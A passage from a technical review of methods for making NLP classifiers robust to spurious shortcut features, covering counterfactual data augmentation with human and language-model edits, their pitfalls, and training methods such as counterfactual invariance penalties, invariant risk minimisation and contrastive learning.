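where m_j is the strength of the feature's link to the label and the noise has a variance of 1. Some features are *robust*, which means that their link to the label is the same in every dataset. A *spurious* feature has a link that can change. The model predicts y with a weighted sum of the features, and the weights that minimise its squared error are

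w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y).

Without edited examples, this gives w_j = m_j ÷ (1 + M), where M is the sum of the squared strengths of all the features. The model weights every feature in proportion to its strength, whether or not the feature is robust.

Now add an edited copy of each example with the label −y. The editor moves the edited feature from an average of y × m_j to −y × m_j, which fits the new label. An unedited feature keeps its average of y × m_j, which is the wrong sign for the new label. Over the originals and copies together, its covariance with the label is

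½ × m_j + ½ × (−m_j) = 0.

An unedited feature's covariance with the edited features cancels, so its weight is zero whether it is robust or spurious. The edit therefore removes the shortcut along with any part of the causal cue that the editor did not change.

In this example, two robust features have strengths 0.6 and 0.8, and a spurious feature has strength 1. The table gives the resulting weights and the accuracy if the model answers with the sign of its weighted sum.

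| Robust features edited | Weights (first, second, spurious) | Accuracy, shortcut as in training (%) | Accuracy, shortcut uninformative (%) | Accuracy, shortcut reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.20, 0.27, 0.33 | 92.1 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| both | 0.30, 0.40, 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| only the first | 0.44, 0, 0 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| only the second | 0, 0.49, 0 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 78.8 |

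Editing both features gives the ideal model. Editing only the weaker one is much better than no editing when the shortcut reverses, but worse when the shortcut becomes uninformative, because the editing then lowers performance more than the shortcut would have. Whether partial editing helps therefore depends on how much of the cue the editors cover and how much the correlations change.

Joshi and He measured error by the average squared difference between a model's output and the ideal model's, on data where the shortcut is uninformative. For a robust part and a spurious part of equal total strength, as here, the error without edits is 1/6, or 0.167. If *a* is the edited share of the squared robust strength, the error after partial editing is

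(1 − a) ÷ (2 × (1 + a)).

This is 0.235 when only the first feature is edited (a = 0.36) and 0.110 when only the second is (a = 0.64). Partial editing is therefore harmful when *a* is below one half. Joshi and He give the limit as about 0.767, but their proof leaves out the covariance between the two robust features. Correcting this narrows the range of *a* in which editing does harm, but their argument still holds.

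### Does this happen with real edits?

Joshi and He sorted the rewritten inference pairs by type of edit. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 rewritten pairs of a single type, then tested it on each type separately. For comparison, they also trained RoBERTa on 1,400 unedited SNLI pairs.

| Training edits | Accuracy on replaced words (%) | On inserted words (%) | On replaced phrases (%) | On changed numbers or quantities (%) | On negation (%) |
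|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary pairs) | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Models trained on replaced or inserted words did best on the kind of edit they were trained on and worse than the comparison model on the other kinds shown. The result for inserted words is more reliable. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different samples of pairs, training on inserted words still lowered accuracy on negation, from 66.8% to 57.8%, but training on replaced words beat ordinary training on every kind of edit. Most of the harm disappeared with a larger training set of 7,000 pairs, only a tenth of which were edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, training on one kind of edit often helped with the others too.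 Real models thus neglect unedited features somewhat, but less than the linear model does.

With the total held at 1,400 pairs, accuracy on MNLI rose as the researchers included more kinds of edit. Adding more data from the same editors did not have the same effect. Rewritten pairs worked better than ordinary ones in training sets below about 2,000 pairs. In larger sets their advantage shrank and ordinary pairs eventually worked better, probably because new edits mostly repeated the old kinds.

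Stronger pre-training also reduced the benefit. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI when trained on rewritten data and 59.7% when trained on ordinary data. RoBERTa, which was pre-trained on more text, scored 70.0% with rewritten data and 73.8% with ordinary data. This fits the earlier finding by Tu and colleagues that better pre-trained models learn more from rare counterexamples, which leaves them less to gain from rewritten examples.

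### How rewriting creates new shortcuts

Rewriting balances the words that editors leave in place, but the words they insert can create new correlations with the label. Adding "not" is an easy way to write a contradiction, and Joshi and He found that hypotheses containing a negation word were contradictions even more often in the rewritten data than in the original pairs. Hypotheses with more than 90% of their words in the premise were also more often entailed.

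The models learned the first of these correlations. On MNLI items where the hypothesis contained a negation word but did not contradict the premise, accuracy was 55.7% after training on rewritten data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data. Huang and colleagues saw a similar loss on an existing test in which every hypothesis ends with "and false is not true", a phrase that does not affect the correct label. RoBERTa did worse on that test when thousands of rewritten pairs were added to the 1,700 original training pairs. Rewriting also did not remove the overlap shortcut. On the non-entailed pairs in HANS, the models in Joshi and He's study scored below 10% with either kind of training data.

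A different problem arises when editors change the shortcut and keep the label. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) considers a model that judges whether product reviews are helpful. The reviewer's opinion of the product should not matter, so an editor rewrites each review as if that opinion had been the opposite. In the paper's example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward and the rest are sarcastic. Sarcastic reviewers write positively about a product they dislike and neutrally about one they like.

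An editor who sees a positive review will assume that the reviewer liked the product and write a negative version. But if the reviewer was sarcastic, the true counterfactual is a neutral review. The edited pair teaches the model to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but does not teach it to treat neutral ones the same way. Mouli and colleagues prove that editing from the most likely context never enforces more invariance than considering every context, and sometimes enforces less. They recommend giving editors all the likely contexts. The proof does not show that the difference in invariance is usually large. In their example, only 5% of reviews are neutral if reviewers like half the products.

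Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, study which changes to the data break a correlation that comes from a hidden common cause. In their analysis, setting the causal feature independently breaks it, even without changing all the other features. Recombining pieces of existing examples does not break the correlation, because each piece keeps the old combination. They tested this only on images, but an editor who built new reviews from whole sentences might have the same problem, since a sentence containing "a dreadful horror film" includes both the genre and the verdict.

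### Recovering the neglected features

One reply to Joshi and He is to collect more varied edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reported better results on sentiment from looser rewrites than from minimal ones, though it used machine-written text. Other researchers kept the human edits and changed the training method.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, say a model has "myopia" when it neglects features that editors left unchanged. RoBERTa trained on ordinary reviews gave a probability of 0.99 that "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style", from a favourable review, was favourable. After training on rewritten reviews, it narrowly classified the same text as unfavourable. Editors mostly change opinion words and leave the sentence structure alone, so the model may have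 learned too little about what "but" does.

Their method, ECF, relies on the original data still containing the neglected features. It adds two penalties to the usual loss. One treats the original and rewritten examples as two environments and favours features that work in both. The other discourages differences between the two members of each pair in the parts of their representations that do not affect the prediction. On natural language inference, ECF raised RoBERTa's average accuracy on MNLI from 71.0% to 72.7%. It also restored the correct answer on the "predictable" review, with a probability of 0.78.

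*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a *contrastive loss*, which pulls together the representations of examples with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. Within an edited pair, only the edited words can separate the two labels. Other examples in the batch differ in many more ways, so separating them requires other features too. The table compares these methods on training sets of equal size. The average covers MNLI and three altered versions of it, one of which is the negation test.

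| Training data and method | BERT, average (%) | BERT, negation test (%) | RoBERTa, average (%) | RoBERTa, negation test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, usual loss | 52.4 | 41.0 | 64.7 | 52.5 |
| Rewritten data, usual loss | 52.7 | 35.4 | 63.8 | 45.8 |
| Rewritten data, ECF | 54.8 | 42.4 | 64.7 | 51.7 |
| Rewritten data, contrastive loss | 55.6 | 39.2 | 66.8 | 55.2 |

With the usual loss, training on the rewritten examples brought almost no average gain and made results on negation worse, as in the earlier studies. The contrastive loss reversed most or all of that decline and gave the best averages. The human edits do not account for all of the improvement, because a contrastive method that used ordinary pairs and their paraphrases gave RoBERTa an average of 65.9%, less than a point below the best result. The same method gave BERT only 52.4%, so the edits mattered more for BERT.

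Qiu and colleagues also trained T5, another pre-trained model, on sets with different numbers of edits per original. One edit per original gave an average of 58.6%, four gave 64.5%, and 20,000 ordinary pairs gave 61.2%. The four-edit set had only 8,300 pairs, so it was more useful per example than ordinary data. But it was also more than twice the size of the one-edit set, so variety alone may not explain the improvement from one edit to four.

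### Evidence from newer studies

All these results come from models that are small by current standards, and Qiu and colleagues list testing larger models as future work. The contrast between BERT and RoBERTa suggests that large models would gain less from rewritten examples, but two models are weak evidence for that prediction.

Recent studies have tested edits written by language models, with conflicting results. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) reports substantial gains in robustness from such edits. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) used the human-rewritten inference pairs to test models trained with machine-written edits in several languages. Adding these edits to the training data made the models less robust in English, the language of the original pairs, but training on edits in several languages together improved results in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

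## Can language models write the counterfactual examples?

Human editors are slow and tend to repeat the same few kinds of change. A program could write many more edits cheaply, but it would have to find the causal cue, change it so that a different label becomes correct, and leave the rest of the text alone.

### Replacing words with their antonyms

The simplest programs change single words. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) began with a classifier that gives each word a fixed weight. Shortcut words can also have large weights, so they looked for pairs of reviews with opposite labels that were nearly identical apart from one word. For example, the pair "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" suggests that "amazing" determines the label. The program then replaced such words with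 antonyms from an online dictionary and reversed the label.

From reviews of Kindle books, the classifier had learned to treat "free" as a sign of an unfavourable opinion, with a weight of −1.41. One such review read "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". The program changed "boring" to "interesting" and labelled the copy favourable, so "free" appeared once with each label. After training on the originals and the copies, the classifier gave "free" a weight of −0.92. The weight did not reach zero, probably because many reviews containing "free" had no word that the program could swap.

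The table gives this classifier's accuracy on original test texts and on versions that people had rewritten to reverse the label.

| Training data | IMDb, original (%) | IMDb, rewritten (%) | Kindle, original (%) | Kindle, rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 81.6 | 61.5 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| With swaps of words the program chose | 74.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 62.4 |
| With swaps of words people chose | 77.3 | 85.7 | 75.2 | 72.0 |
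| With human rewrites | 81.8 | 86.9 | – | – |

The fully automatic version gained 13 points on the rewritten IMDb reviews but lost seven on the originals. It identified only 32 words as causal for IMDb, and five of those were wrong. When people supplied a list of 282 words, the swaps did almost as well on the rewritten reviews as 1,700 human rewrites. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing which words to change, and a person can write that list much faster than they can rewrite 1,700 reviews.

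A word swap can also leave the opinion unchanged. *NeuroCounterfactuals* gives the example of a review that attacks a film of *Wuthering Heights*, saying it is "amazing they had the guts" to use the title. Wang and Culotta's method changes "amazing" to "unimpressive" and labels the result favourable, but the review is still a complaint, so a classifier trained on it would learn from a wrong label.

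Other sentences need more than one swap. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a review that calls a film "interesting and important". Changing only the first adjective produces "boring and important", which is neither clear praise nor a clear complaint. The paper's program searches for groups of up to three words whose joint replacement most changes a trained classifier's prediction, so it can produce "boring and unimportant". But that classifier learned from the original data. If it relied on the name "Spielberg", removing the name would also change its prediction, and the search could treat the name as part of the cue.

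### Generating edits and filtering them

A language model can rewrite whole phrases, so it isn't limited to the changes listed in a dictionary of antonyms. In *AutoCAD*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used a classifier to find the words that most affected the classifier's answer, blanked them out, and had the language model T5 fill the gaps to suit a new label. They kept an edit only if the same classifier gave it that label. For instance, in a sentence about a group of men, T5 replaced "riding bicycles in a line" with "sitting in a crowded cafe", which contradicts the hypothesis that the men are riding together.

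Across six inference tests that differed from the training data, BERT averaged 60.4% without edits, 65.4% with human edits and 68.4% with AutoCAD's edits. For the largest RoBERTa model, the averages were 75.1%, 78.1% and 78.3%. AutoCAD's edits beat the human edits by only 0.2 points on this stronger model, even though the program worked from 20,000 examples and the human editors from about 1,700.

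Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, used a much larger generator, GPT-3, and a separate model as the filter. Their method has four steps:

1. A parser divides the premise of an SNLI example into phrases.
2. For each phrase, GPT-3 writes a replacement meant to make the unchanged hypothesis true, false or merely possible.
3. Simple rules discard replacements that copy the prompt, rely on common negation words or repeat too much of the hypothesis.
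4. A "teacher" model, already trained on inference, estimates the probability of the new label before and after the edit. The program keeps edits that raise it by a large margin.

*CORE* (2022) also uses GPT-3 as an editor, but supplies it with retrieved text to draw on.

Chen and colleagues trained the largest RoBERTa model on several training sets. The table averages the scores they report on seven robustness tests (including HANS), three out-of-distribution tests and three sets of counterfactual pairs.

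| Training data | Examples | Robustness (%) | Out-of-distribution (%) | Both members right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of SNLI | 100,000 | 74.8 | 76.8 | 49.8 |
| With edits from Tailor, an earlier generator | 192,457 | 67.2 | 67.1 | 45.0 |
| With human edits | 108,330 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 53.5 |
| With DISCO edits | 165,418 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 57.4 |
| DISCO data alone | 75,000 | 79.9 | 79.3 | 59.3 |

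By these averages, adding DISCO edits raised robustness by 5.1 points, out-of-distribution accuracy by 2.6 and consistency across pairs by 7.5. The paper's summary gives 6.5, 2.7 and 8.1. Tailor added even more examples but made the model worse on all three measures, so a large number of edits is not enough to improve a model.

GPT-3 also wrote the edits in two of the three sets of test pairs, which may have favoured DISCO. On the third set, which people wrote, the model got both members of a pair right 59.1% of the time when trained without edits, 63.6% with human edits and 64.1% with DISCO's. The evidence that DISCO's edits help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they work better than human edits, especially as there were about eight times as many DISCO examples.

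### More recent generators

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, directs the edits at particular shortcuts. The method scores every two-word phrase in SNLI against each label:

score = log(times the phrase and label occur together) × log[P(label | phrase) ÷ P(label)].

"Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction, so it scores about 7.5 × 1.1, or 8.2. "In the" is far more common but appears in a contradiction only 42% of the time, so it scores about 2. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the premises of examples with high-scoring phrases and keeps the hypotheses unchanged. If the hypothesis is "The boys are outside", a new premise that puts them on an indoor trampoline makes it false. Each phrase then occurs equally often with the old label and a new one.

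The model was ELECTRA-Small, a small relative of BERT that had already been trained on SNLI. Román Jaimes trained it further on the originals and their edits, either alone or mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples, newly sampled for each pass through the data.

| Further training | Accuracy on SNLI (%) | Both members of a pair right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 63.5 |
| Edited pairs only | 84.1 | 81.0 |
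| Edited pairs and fresh ordinary examples | 88.4 | 81.0 |

The edits produced the whole gain in consistency, and the balanced sampling prevented most of the loss on ordinary examples. The 468 test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs and targeted many of the same phrases. Results on them show that the model learned to handle this kind of edit, but reveal little about how well it would do on inference data from other sources.

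*COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that edits be small. A language model first breaks a text into triples of subject, relation and object. For example, "I love In-N-Out. Their burger feels incredibly fresh" becomes (I, love, In-N-Out) and (their burger, feels, incredibly fresh). A vote among several classifiers then determines which triples to change. The program changes triples containing words important to most of the classifiers and keeps those containing words important to only a few. The language model then writes a new text from the changed and kept triples.

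The vote is meant to separate causal words from shortcuts, on the assumption that different models learn different shortcuts. However, all of the models are likely to learn a shortcut that is strong in the training data. For example, classifiers trained on SNLI are all likely to treat "nobody" as important, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a word is causal.

Adding CoBA's texts to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on human-rewritten reviews from 52.3% to 87.2%. Most of this 35-point gain may reflect the surprisingly low baseline, since BERT trained without any edits scored 82.2% in Kaushik and colleagues' study and 87.5% in Wen and colleagues'. On rewritten inference pairs, accuracy rose by 5.6 points to 75.8%, close to AutoCAD's 75.6%.

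### Rewriting the shortcut instead of the cue

The methods described so far change the label, but a language model can also change the shortcut and keep the label. *Bot Meets Shortcut*, by Zheng, Wan and colleagues, does this for programs that detect automated social-media accounts. In one training set, bots wrote cheerful posts and humans wrote negative ones, and the test set reversed the pattern. Similar sets used emotion, topic and personal values as the shortcut. These shifts lowered accuracy by a relative 32% on average across the detectors and test conditions.

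To weaken the correlation, they had a DeepSeek model rewrite posts with a different tone or topic while keeping the signs that a bot or a human wrote them. They used the rewrites in three ways: to balance each user's posts, to balance the whole training set, and to train the component that turns text into numbers so that it represents a post and its rewrite similarly. The table shows how the third method affected a text-based detector's accuracy on the reversed test set when sentiment was the shortcut.

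| Dataset | Trained without the shortcut (%) | Trained with the shortcut (%) | After the remedy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2015 | 94.5 | 56.5 | 86.4 |
| Cresci-2017 | 88.4 | 28.7 | 69.0 |
| Twibot-20 | 68.2 | 5.1 | 41.5 |

Zheng and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 56% across all their remedies, but this figure depends heavily on Twibot-20. The rise from 5.1% to 41.5% counts as a 715% improvement, even though the detector still does worse than guessing. Without the reversed Twibot-20 tests, the average for the text-based detector is about 20%. The remedies clearly help when the shortcut is this strong, but they often recover only part of the lost accuracy.

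### Checking the edits

An edit meant to change the label is useful only if the new label is correct. Chen and colleagues checked this by having three annotators label each of 510 new sentence pairs without seeing the originals. The majority chose the intended label for 83.1% of DISCO's pairs and 82.6% of human-written ones, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. GPT-3 was better than people at writing premises that turned a contradiction into an entailment (92% against 82%), but worse at writing contradictions (76% to 79% against 86%), often producing neutral pairs instead.

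Because human checks are expensive, most methods use another model to check the examples, and that model may rely on the same shortcut that the edits are meant to remove. In the earlier bat example, with its invented numbers, a classifier that had learned the shortcut could still answer "club" for "The bat flapped past the ball", with a probability of 69%. Suppose a generator wrote this sentence with the label "animal". A filter like AutoCAD's keeps an example only if the classifier agrees with the new label, so it would discard this one, even though the training data lacks such examples. Wen and colleagues limit the problem by editing only examples that the classifier originally got right, but it got many of those right because of the shortcut.

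DISCO's filter is less prone to this error because it measures a change in probability. If "swung" favours the club by 9 to 1, the same classifier gives "animal" a probability of 0.6% for "The player swung the bat at the ball" and 31% for the edited sentence. The classifier still gets the edited sentence wrong, but the probability rises enough that the filter might keep the edit. Román Jaimes uses two language models as judges and requires both to approve. One judge, GPT-5-mini, also wrote the edits, so it may miss its own mistakes.

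An edited example can have a correct label even if the edit changed more than the cue. In one of CoBA's examples, the original premise describes a woman on her phone by the ocean, and the hypothesis says that she is discussing plans with her boyfriend. The new pair is about a man, and its hypothesis says that he is in a new car. The label changes from neutral to contradiction, but the person's gender, the setting and the topic of the conversation change too. Jin and colleagues accept such changes for variety. However, the extra changes give a model trained on the pair less indication of which one altered the label.

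Zheng and colleagues have the opposite concern, since their edits must preserve the label. They report that the rewrites kept about 70% of the original wording and had almost the same numerical representation. Neither measure shows that a rewritten post still looks like it came from the same kind of author, human or bot. To argue that it does, they cite earlier research that found language models good at telling the two apart. The method is also awkward for this task, because once DeepSeek rewrites a person's post, the training data contains machine-written text labeled "human".

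Generators can also introduce shortcuts of their own, as human editors did by adding "not" to create contradictions. DISCO's rules against negation and heavy overlap guard against two known cases. Its edits were much more varied than the human ones, scoring 0.23 against 0.79 on a measure of how much the texts repeat one another. But varied wording can still be linked to the label. In Román Jaimes's data, every edited premise produces either entailment or contradiction, so a model that learned to recognise GPT-5-mini's style could rule out "neutral" without reading the hypothesis. Jin and colleagues warn that reducing text to triples may create new spurious patterns, and they did not extensively check the accuracy of the triples or the rebuilt texts.

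### Word senses and roles

Most of these experiments concern inference or opinions, so they offer little evidence about the errors with word senses and thematic roles described earlier. For word senses, the closest training method, by de Sá and colleagues, brought small gains without needing a language model to write new text. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a method for translation that uses language models to replace a phrase and its translation together. This could place ambiguous words in new contexts, but it does not target them specifically.

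Relation classification, the task of identifying how two things in a sentence are related, comes closer to thematic roles. In *Automatically Generating Counterfactuals for Relation Classification*, Zhang, Qian and Zhang (2022) kept the two things fixed and changed the words that connect them. In "They drank wine produced by wineries", the wineries are the wine's producer. Replacing "produced by" with "bought from" makes them only its origin. Their program found replacements by comparing the grammatical structure of sentences with different labels, and kept an edit if it changed a trained classifier's answer.

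The gains were largest for the weakest model. On text from three new domains, a model without general pre-training improved by 2.3 to 4.1 points, and one based on BERT improved by 0.5 to 1.0. Some edits were ungrammatical, such as one that changed "wounds caused by" to "wounds caused produced by". The method also never swaps the two participants, so it does not test whether a model can tell "the waitress served the customer" from "the customer served the waitress".

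HANS does include such exchanges among its sentence pairs. DISCO's edits raised RoBERTa's score on it from 65.8% to 70.1%, while human edits left it almost unchanged at 65.5%. Training instead on WANLI, a set of new examples that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled, gave 89.4%, and adding DISCO's edits lowered this to 87.4%. On this test, at least, new examples with human labels helped far more than counterfactual edits.

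## Can a model be trained to rely on causal features alone?

Counterfactual examples change the training data, but the model still has to learn which features matter. Other methods intervene more directly, and must first identify the causal features and then make the model's answer depend only on them.

### Estimating the effect of one word

The most reliable way to find out whether a word affects the label is to change the word and ask a person to label the new sentence. Doing this for thousands of words takes a lot of human labeling, so *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) uses comparisons already in the data. For each sentence containing a word, the program removes the word and searches the sentences that lack it for the most similar context. It uses BERT's representations to compare contexts of up to five words on either side.

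| Sentence with the word | Closest match | Difference in label |
|---|---|---|
| "it's refreshing to see a movie that" (favourable) | "it's rare to see a movie that" (unfavourable) | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" (favourable) | "it works under the direction of kevin" (favourable) | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The word's estimated effect is the average difference over all N sentences that contain it:

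effect of word = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (label of sentence − label of its match).

This is an estimate from existing data, so it can be wrong if the assumptions behind such estimates fail. Feder and colleagues list these assumptions, including that no unmeasured factor influences both the treatment (here, the word) and the outcome. Film reviews can easily violate this last assumption. Suppose that 80% of sentences naming Spielberg are favourable because the films are good, while their matches are evenly split. Ten words of context can't control for the quality of a film, so the estimated effect is 0.6 even though the name itself has no effect.

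Wang and Culotta therefore labelled between 113 and 264 words per dataset by hand as genuine or spurious, and trained a second classifier to predict these labels from the estimated effect together with the closeness of the matches and similar information. Given one word of each kind, it ranked them correctly 66% to 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on words from one dataset ranked pairs from another correctly 70% to 74% of the time.

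They then removed the words most likely to be spurious from a simple review classifier. Its performance on the same kind of ranking measure rose by up to 20 points for films and 30 for Kindle books on sentences where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label, but fell by about 20 points on sentences where it pointed to the right one. There were more of the latter, so performance on the two groups combined gradually declined.

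### Proposing shortcuts and then testing them

Matching estimates whether a word affects the label, but not whether a trained model uses the word. UNMASK, the system with which Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine shortcuts in BERT and six in RoBERTa, examines the model as well:

1. A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation word in the hypothesis. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
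2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking.
3. A screening test looks at examples where the pattern is present but the correct label is a different one. If the classifier still predicts the pattern's usual label unusually often, the pattern goes forward.
4. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of the text while trying to keep the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the label. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the classifier's probability for the associated label reliably falls.

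In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

The fourth step changed some conclusions. When "always" or "every" appeared in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher, yet neither classifier relied on this pattern. On two sets of film reviews, the system could test 13 patterns and confirmed none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because the task measures words of praise and complaint. An edit that removes "wonderful" but keeps the review favourable has to leave or add other praise, so a classifier that reads praise correctly should not change its answer. The result does not rule out shortcuts in film reviews that the system never proposed.

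The same lines of code can sort training examples into groups by pattern and label. Corrective methods need these groups, which people usually have to mark by hand. One such method reweights the examples and combines the main classifier with a small one that sees only the patterns, so that the main classifier gains less from learning them. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. For detecting toxic online comments, retraining only BERT's final layer on balanced groups worked better. Accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, defined by label and the identity mentioned, rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study with hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%.

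UNMASK can find only patterns that such code can express, which excludes topic and most aspects of style. When patterns occur together, it removes them in a single edit, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each one contributes.

### Defining invariance to the shortcut

Once someone has identified the shortcut, the next task is to stop the model from using it. Veitch and colleagues give this aim an exact definition. Let Z be the shortcut, say a film's genre, and let X(z) be the review that would have existed if the genre had been z and everything else had stayed the same. They call a predictor, written f, *counterfactually invariant* to Z when changing Z alone never changes its output:

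f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Turning a horror film into a romance would then leave the predicted verdict unchanged. Ordinary data contain only one version of each review, so a developer cannot check this directly. But an invariant predictor must also satisfy a condition that ordinary data can reveal, and Veitch and colleagues prove that the condition depends on how the text and the label arose:

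- If the label shapes the text, f(X) is independent of Z among examples with the same label.
- If the text causes the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to Z, f(X) is independent of Z over all examples together.

In a third case, the text causes the label, but the link to Z comes from how someone selected the examples. The first condition then applies, provided the link is purely spurious.

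A reviewer's opinion shapes the review, so the first condition applies to film verdicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the films are romances and half are horror films, and that 80% of romance reviews and 40% of horror reviews are favourable. A model that identifies every verdict correctly and ignores genre predicts "favourable" for 80% of the romance reviews and 40% of the horror reviews. The first condition holds because the model gives the same answer for favourable reviews of either genre. The second fails because the model predicts "favourable" more often for romances than for horror films.

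To meet the second condition, the model would have to predict "favourable" equally often for both genres, which would limit its accuracy to 80%. It would also have to *use* the genre, by applying a stricter standard to romances. A model that ignored genre could meet the condition only if its answers carried no information about the verdict.

The opposite mistake is possible when the text causes the label. For example, readers decide whether a product review is helpful after reading it. Suppose half of positive reviews and half of negative reviews are detailed, and positive reviews receive more helpful votes only because most of them are about books, whose readers vote generously.

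| Review | Positive reviews marked helpful (%) | Critical reviews marked helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 90 | 60 |
| Not detailed | 50 | 20 |

A model that relies only on how detailed a review is predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the critical ones, so it meets the second condition. But critical reviews depend more on detail to win votes, so among reviews that readers marked helpful, 75% of the critical ones are detailed, compared with 64% of the positive ones. Enforcing the first condition would therefore penalise this model even though its predictions don't depend on the reviewer's opinion of the product.

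Veitch and colleagues turned each condition into a penalty on the training loss. The penalty measures the distance between the model's output distributions for the two values of Z, either overall or within each label. In one experiment on BERT, they altered "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that the altered forms correlated with the rating. The matching penalty reduced to 1.4% the share of predictions that flipped when the alteration changed, while the mismatched penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, with lower accuracy. In a second experiment, where the label shaped the text and the shortcut was sentiment, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was without a penalty.

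They also tried the method on MNLI, with negation words in the hypothesis as the shortcut. Annotators wrote each hypothesis to fit a label they had been given, so the label came first. The within-label penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, with a small loss in overall accuracy, while the other penalty brought no improvement. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every example.

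The method needs the direction of causation and, for every training example, the value of the shortcut or a stand-in for it. Even then, meeting the condition does not guarantee invariance, since a model can satisfy it on average and still change its answer on individual texts. Full invariance may also discard useful information. If enthusiasm leads reviewers to write in more detail, an invariant predictor has to ignore that detail, even though it helps readers in every setting.

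### Learning from several datasets, or from substitutions

*Invariant risk minimisation* does not require anyone to name the shortcut. It requires training data from several sources, called environments, in which the shortcut's correlation with the label differs. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed it in 2019, with an objective that *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) restates. Training looks for a representation of the text, Φ, and a classifier on top of it, w, that minimise

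the sum over environments e of loss_e(w ∘ Φ),

subject to w being the best possible classifier on Φ in every environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) calls the resulting combination an invariant predictor.

The log-odds formula shows why this could work. If a shortcut appears in 90% of examples of one class and 10% of the other in the first environment, its best weight is 2.2. If it appears in 60% and 40% in the second, its best weight there is 0.4. No single classifier that uses the shortcut is best in both environments, so the constraint favours a representation without it. The constraint would not exclude a shortcut with the same correlation in every environment.

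The main objection is that a model can almost satisfy the constraint and still gain very little protection. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs, in a simplified mathematical setting, a predictor that incurs almost no penalty and matches the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all the training data, but behaves like an ordinarily trained model on all other inputs. If the test data are far enough from the training data, nearly all of them are among these other inputs, and the protection is lost.

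Causally contrastive learning (*C2L*; Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) looks for causal words one sentence at a time. It starts with a trained classifier and picks the word that most affects the classifier's loss. BERT generates four substitutes for the word, and the classifier labels the four new sentences. If the labels are evenly split between the classes, the word counts as causal. If not, the method moves to the next word. Further training uses two altered copies of each text, one with the causal word blanked out and one with another word blanked out. A contrastive loss pushes the original text's representation away from the first copy's and towards the second's.

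In the sentence "celebrity cameos do not automatically equal laughs", the classifier's gradients identified "celebrity" as important, but the vote selected "not". For BERT trained only on original reviews, accuracy on human-rewritten film reviews rose from 89.3% to 92.6%. On rewritten inference pairs, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 54.5%, a gain no larger than the variation between training runs.

As in the search for word groups, the main weakness is that the classifier used to pick out the causal words may itself rely on a shortcut such as "Spielberg". Taking four votes reduces the effect of random mistakes but not of consistent ones.

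### Replacing events with letters

For some tasks, a developer knows in advance that a whole class of words is irrelevant. In a logic puzzle, for example, the conclusion follows from the form of the statements, whatever they are about. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, use this knowledge to remove shortcuts that a large model learned in pre-training. GPT-4o-mini finds the events in a question, such as "husbands set the alarm", and replaces them with placeholders. A program then assigns random capital letters to the placeholders, so that no letter can become a new shortcut. Gui and Ji train the model on the converted questions and convert every test question the same way.

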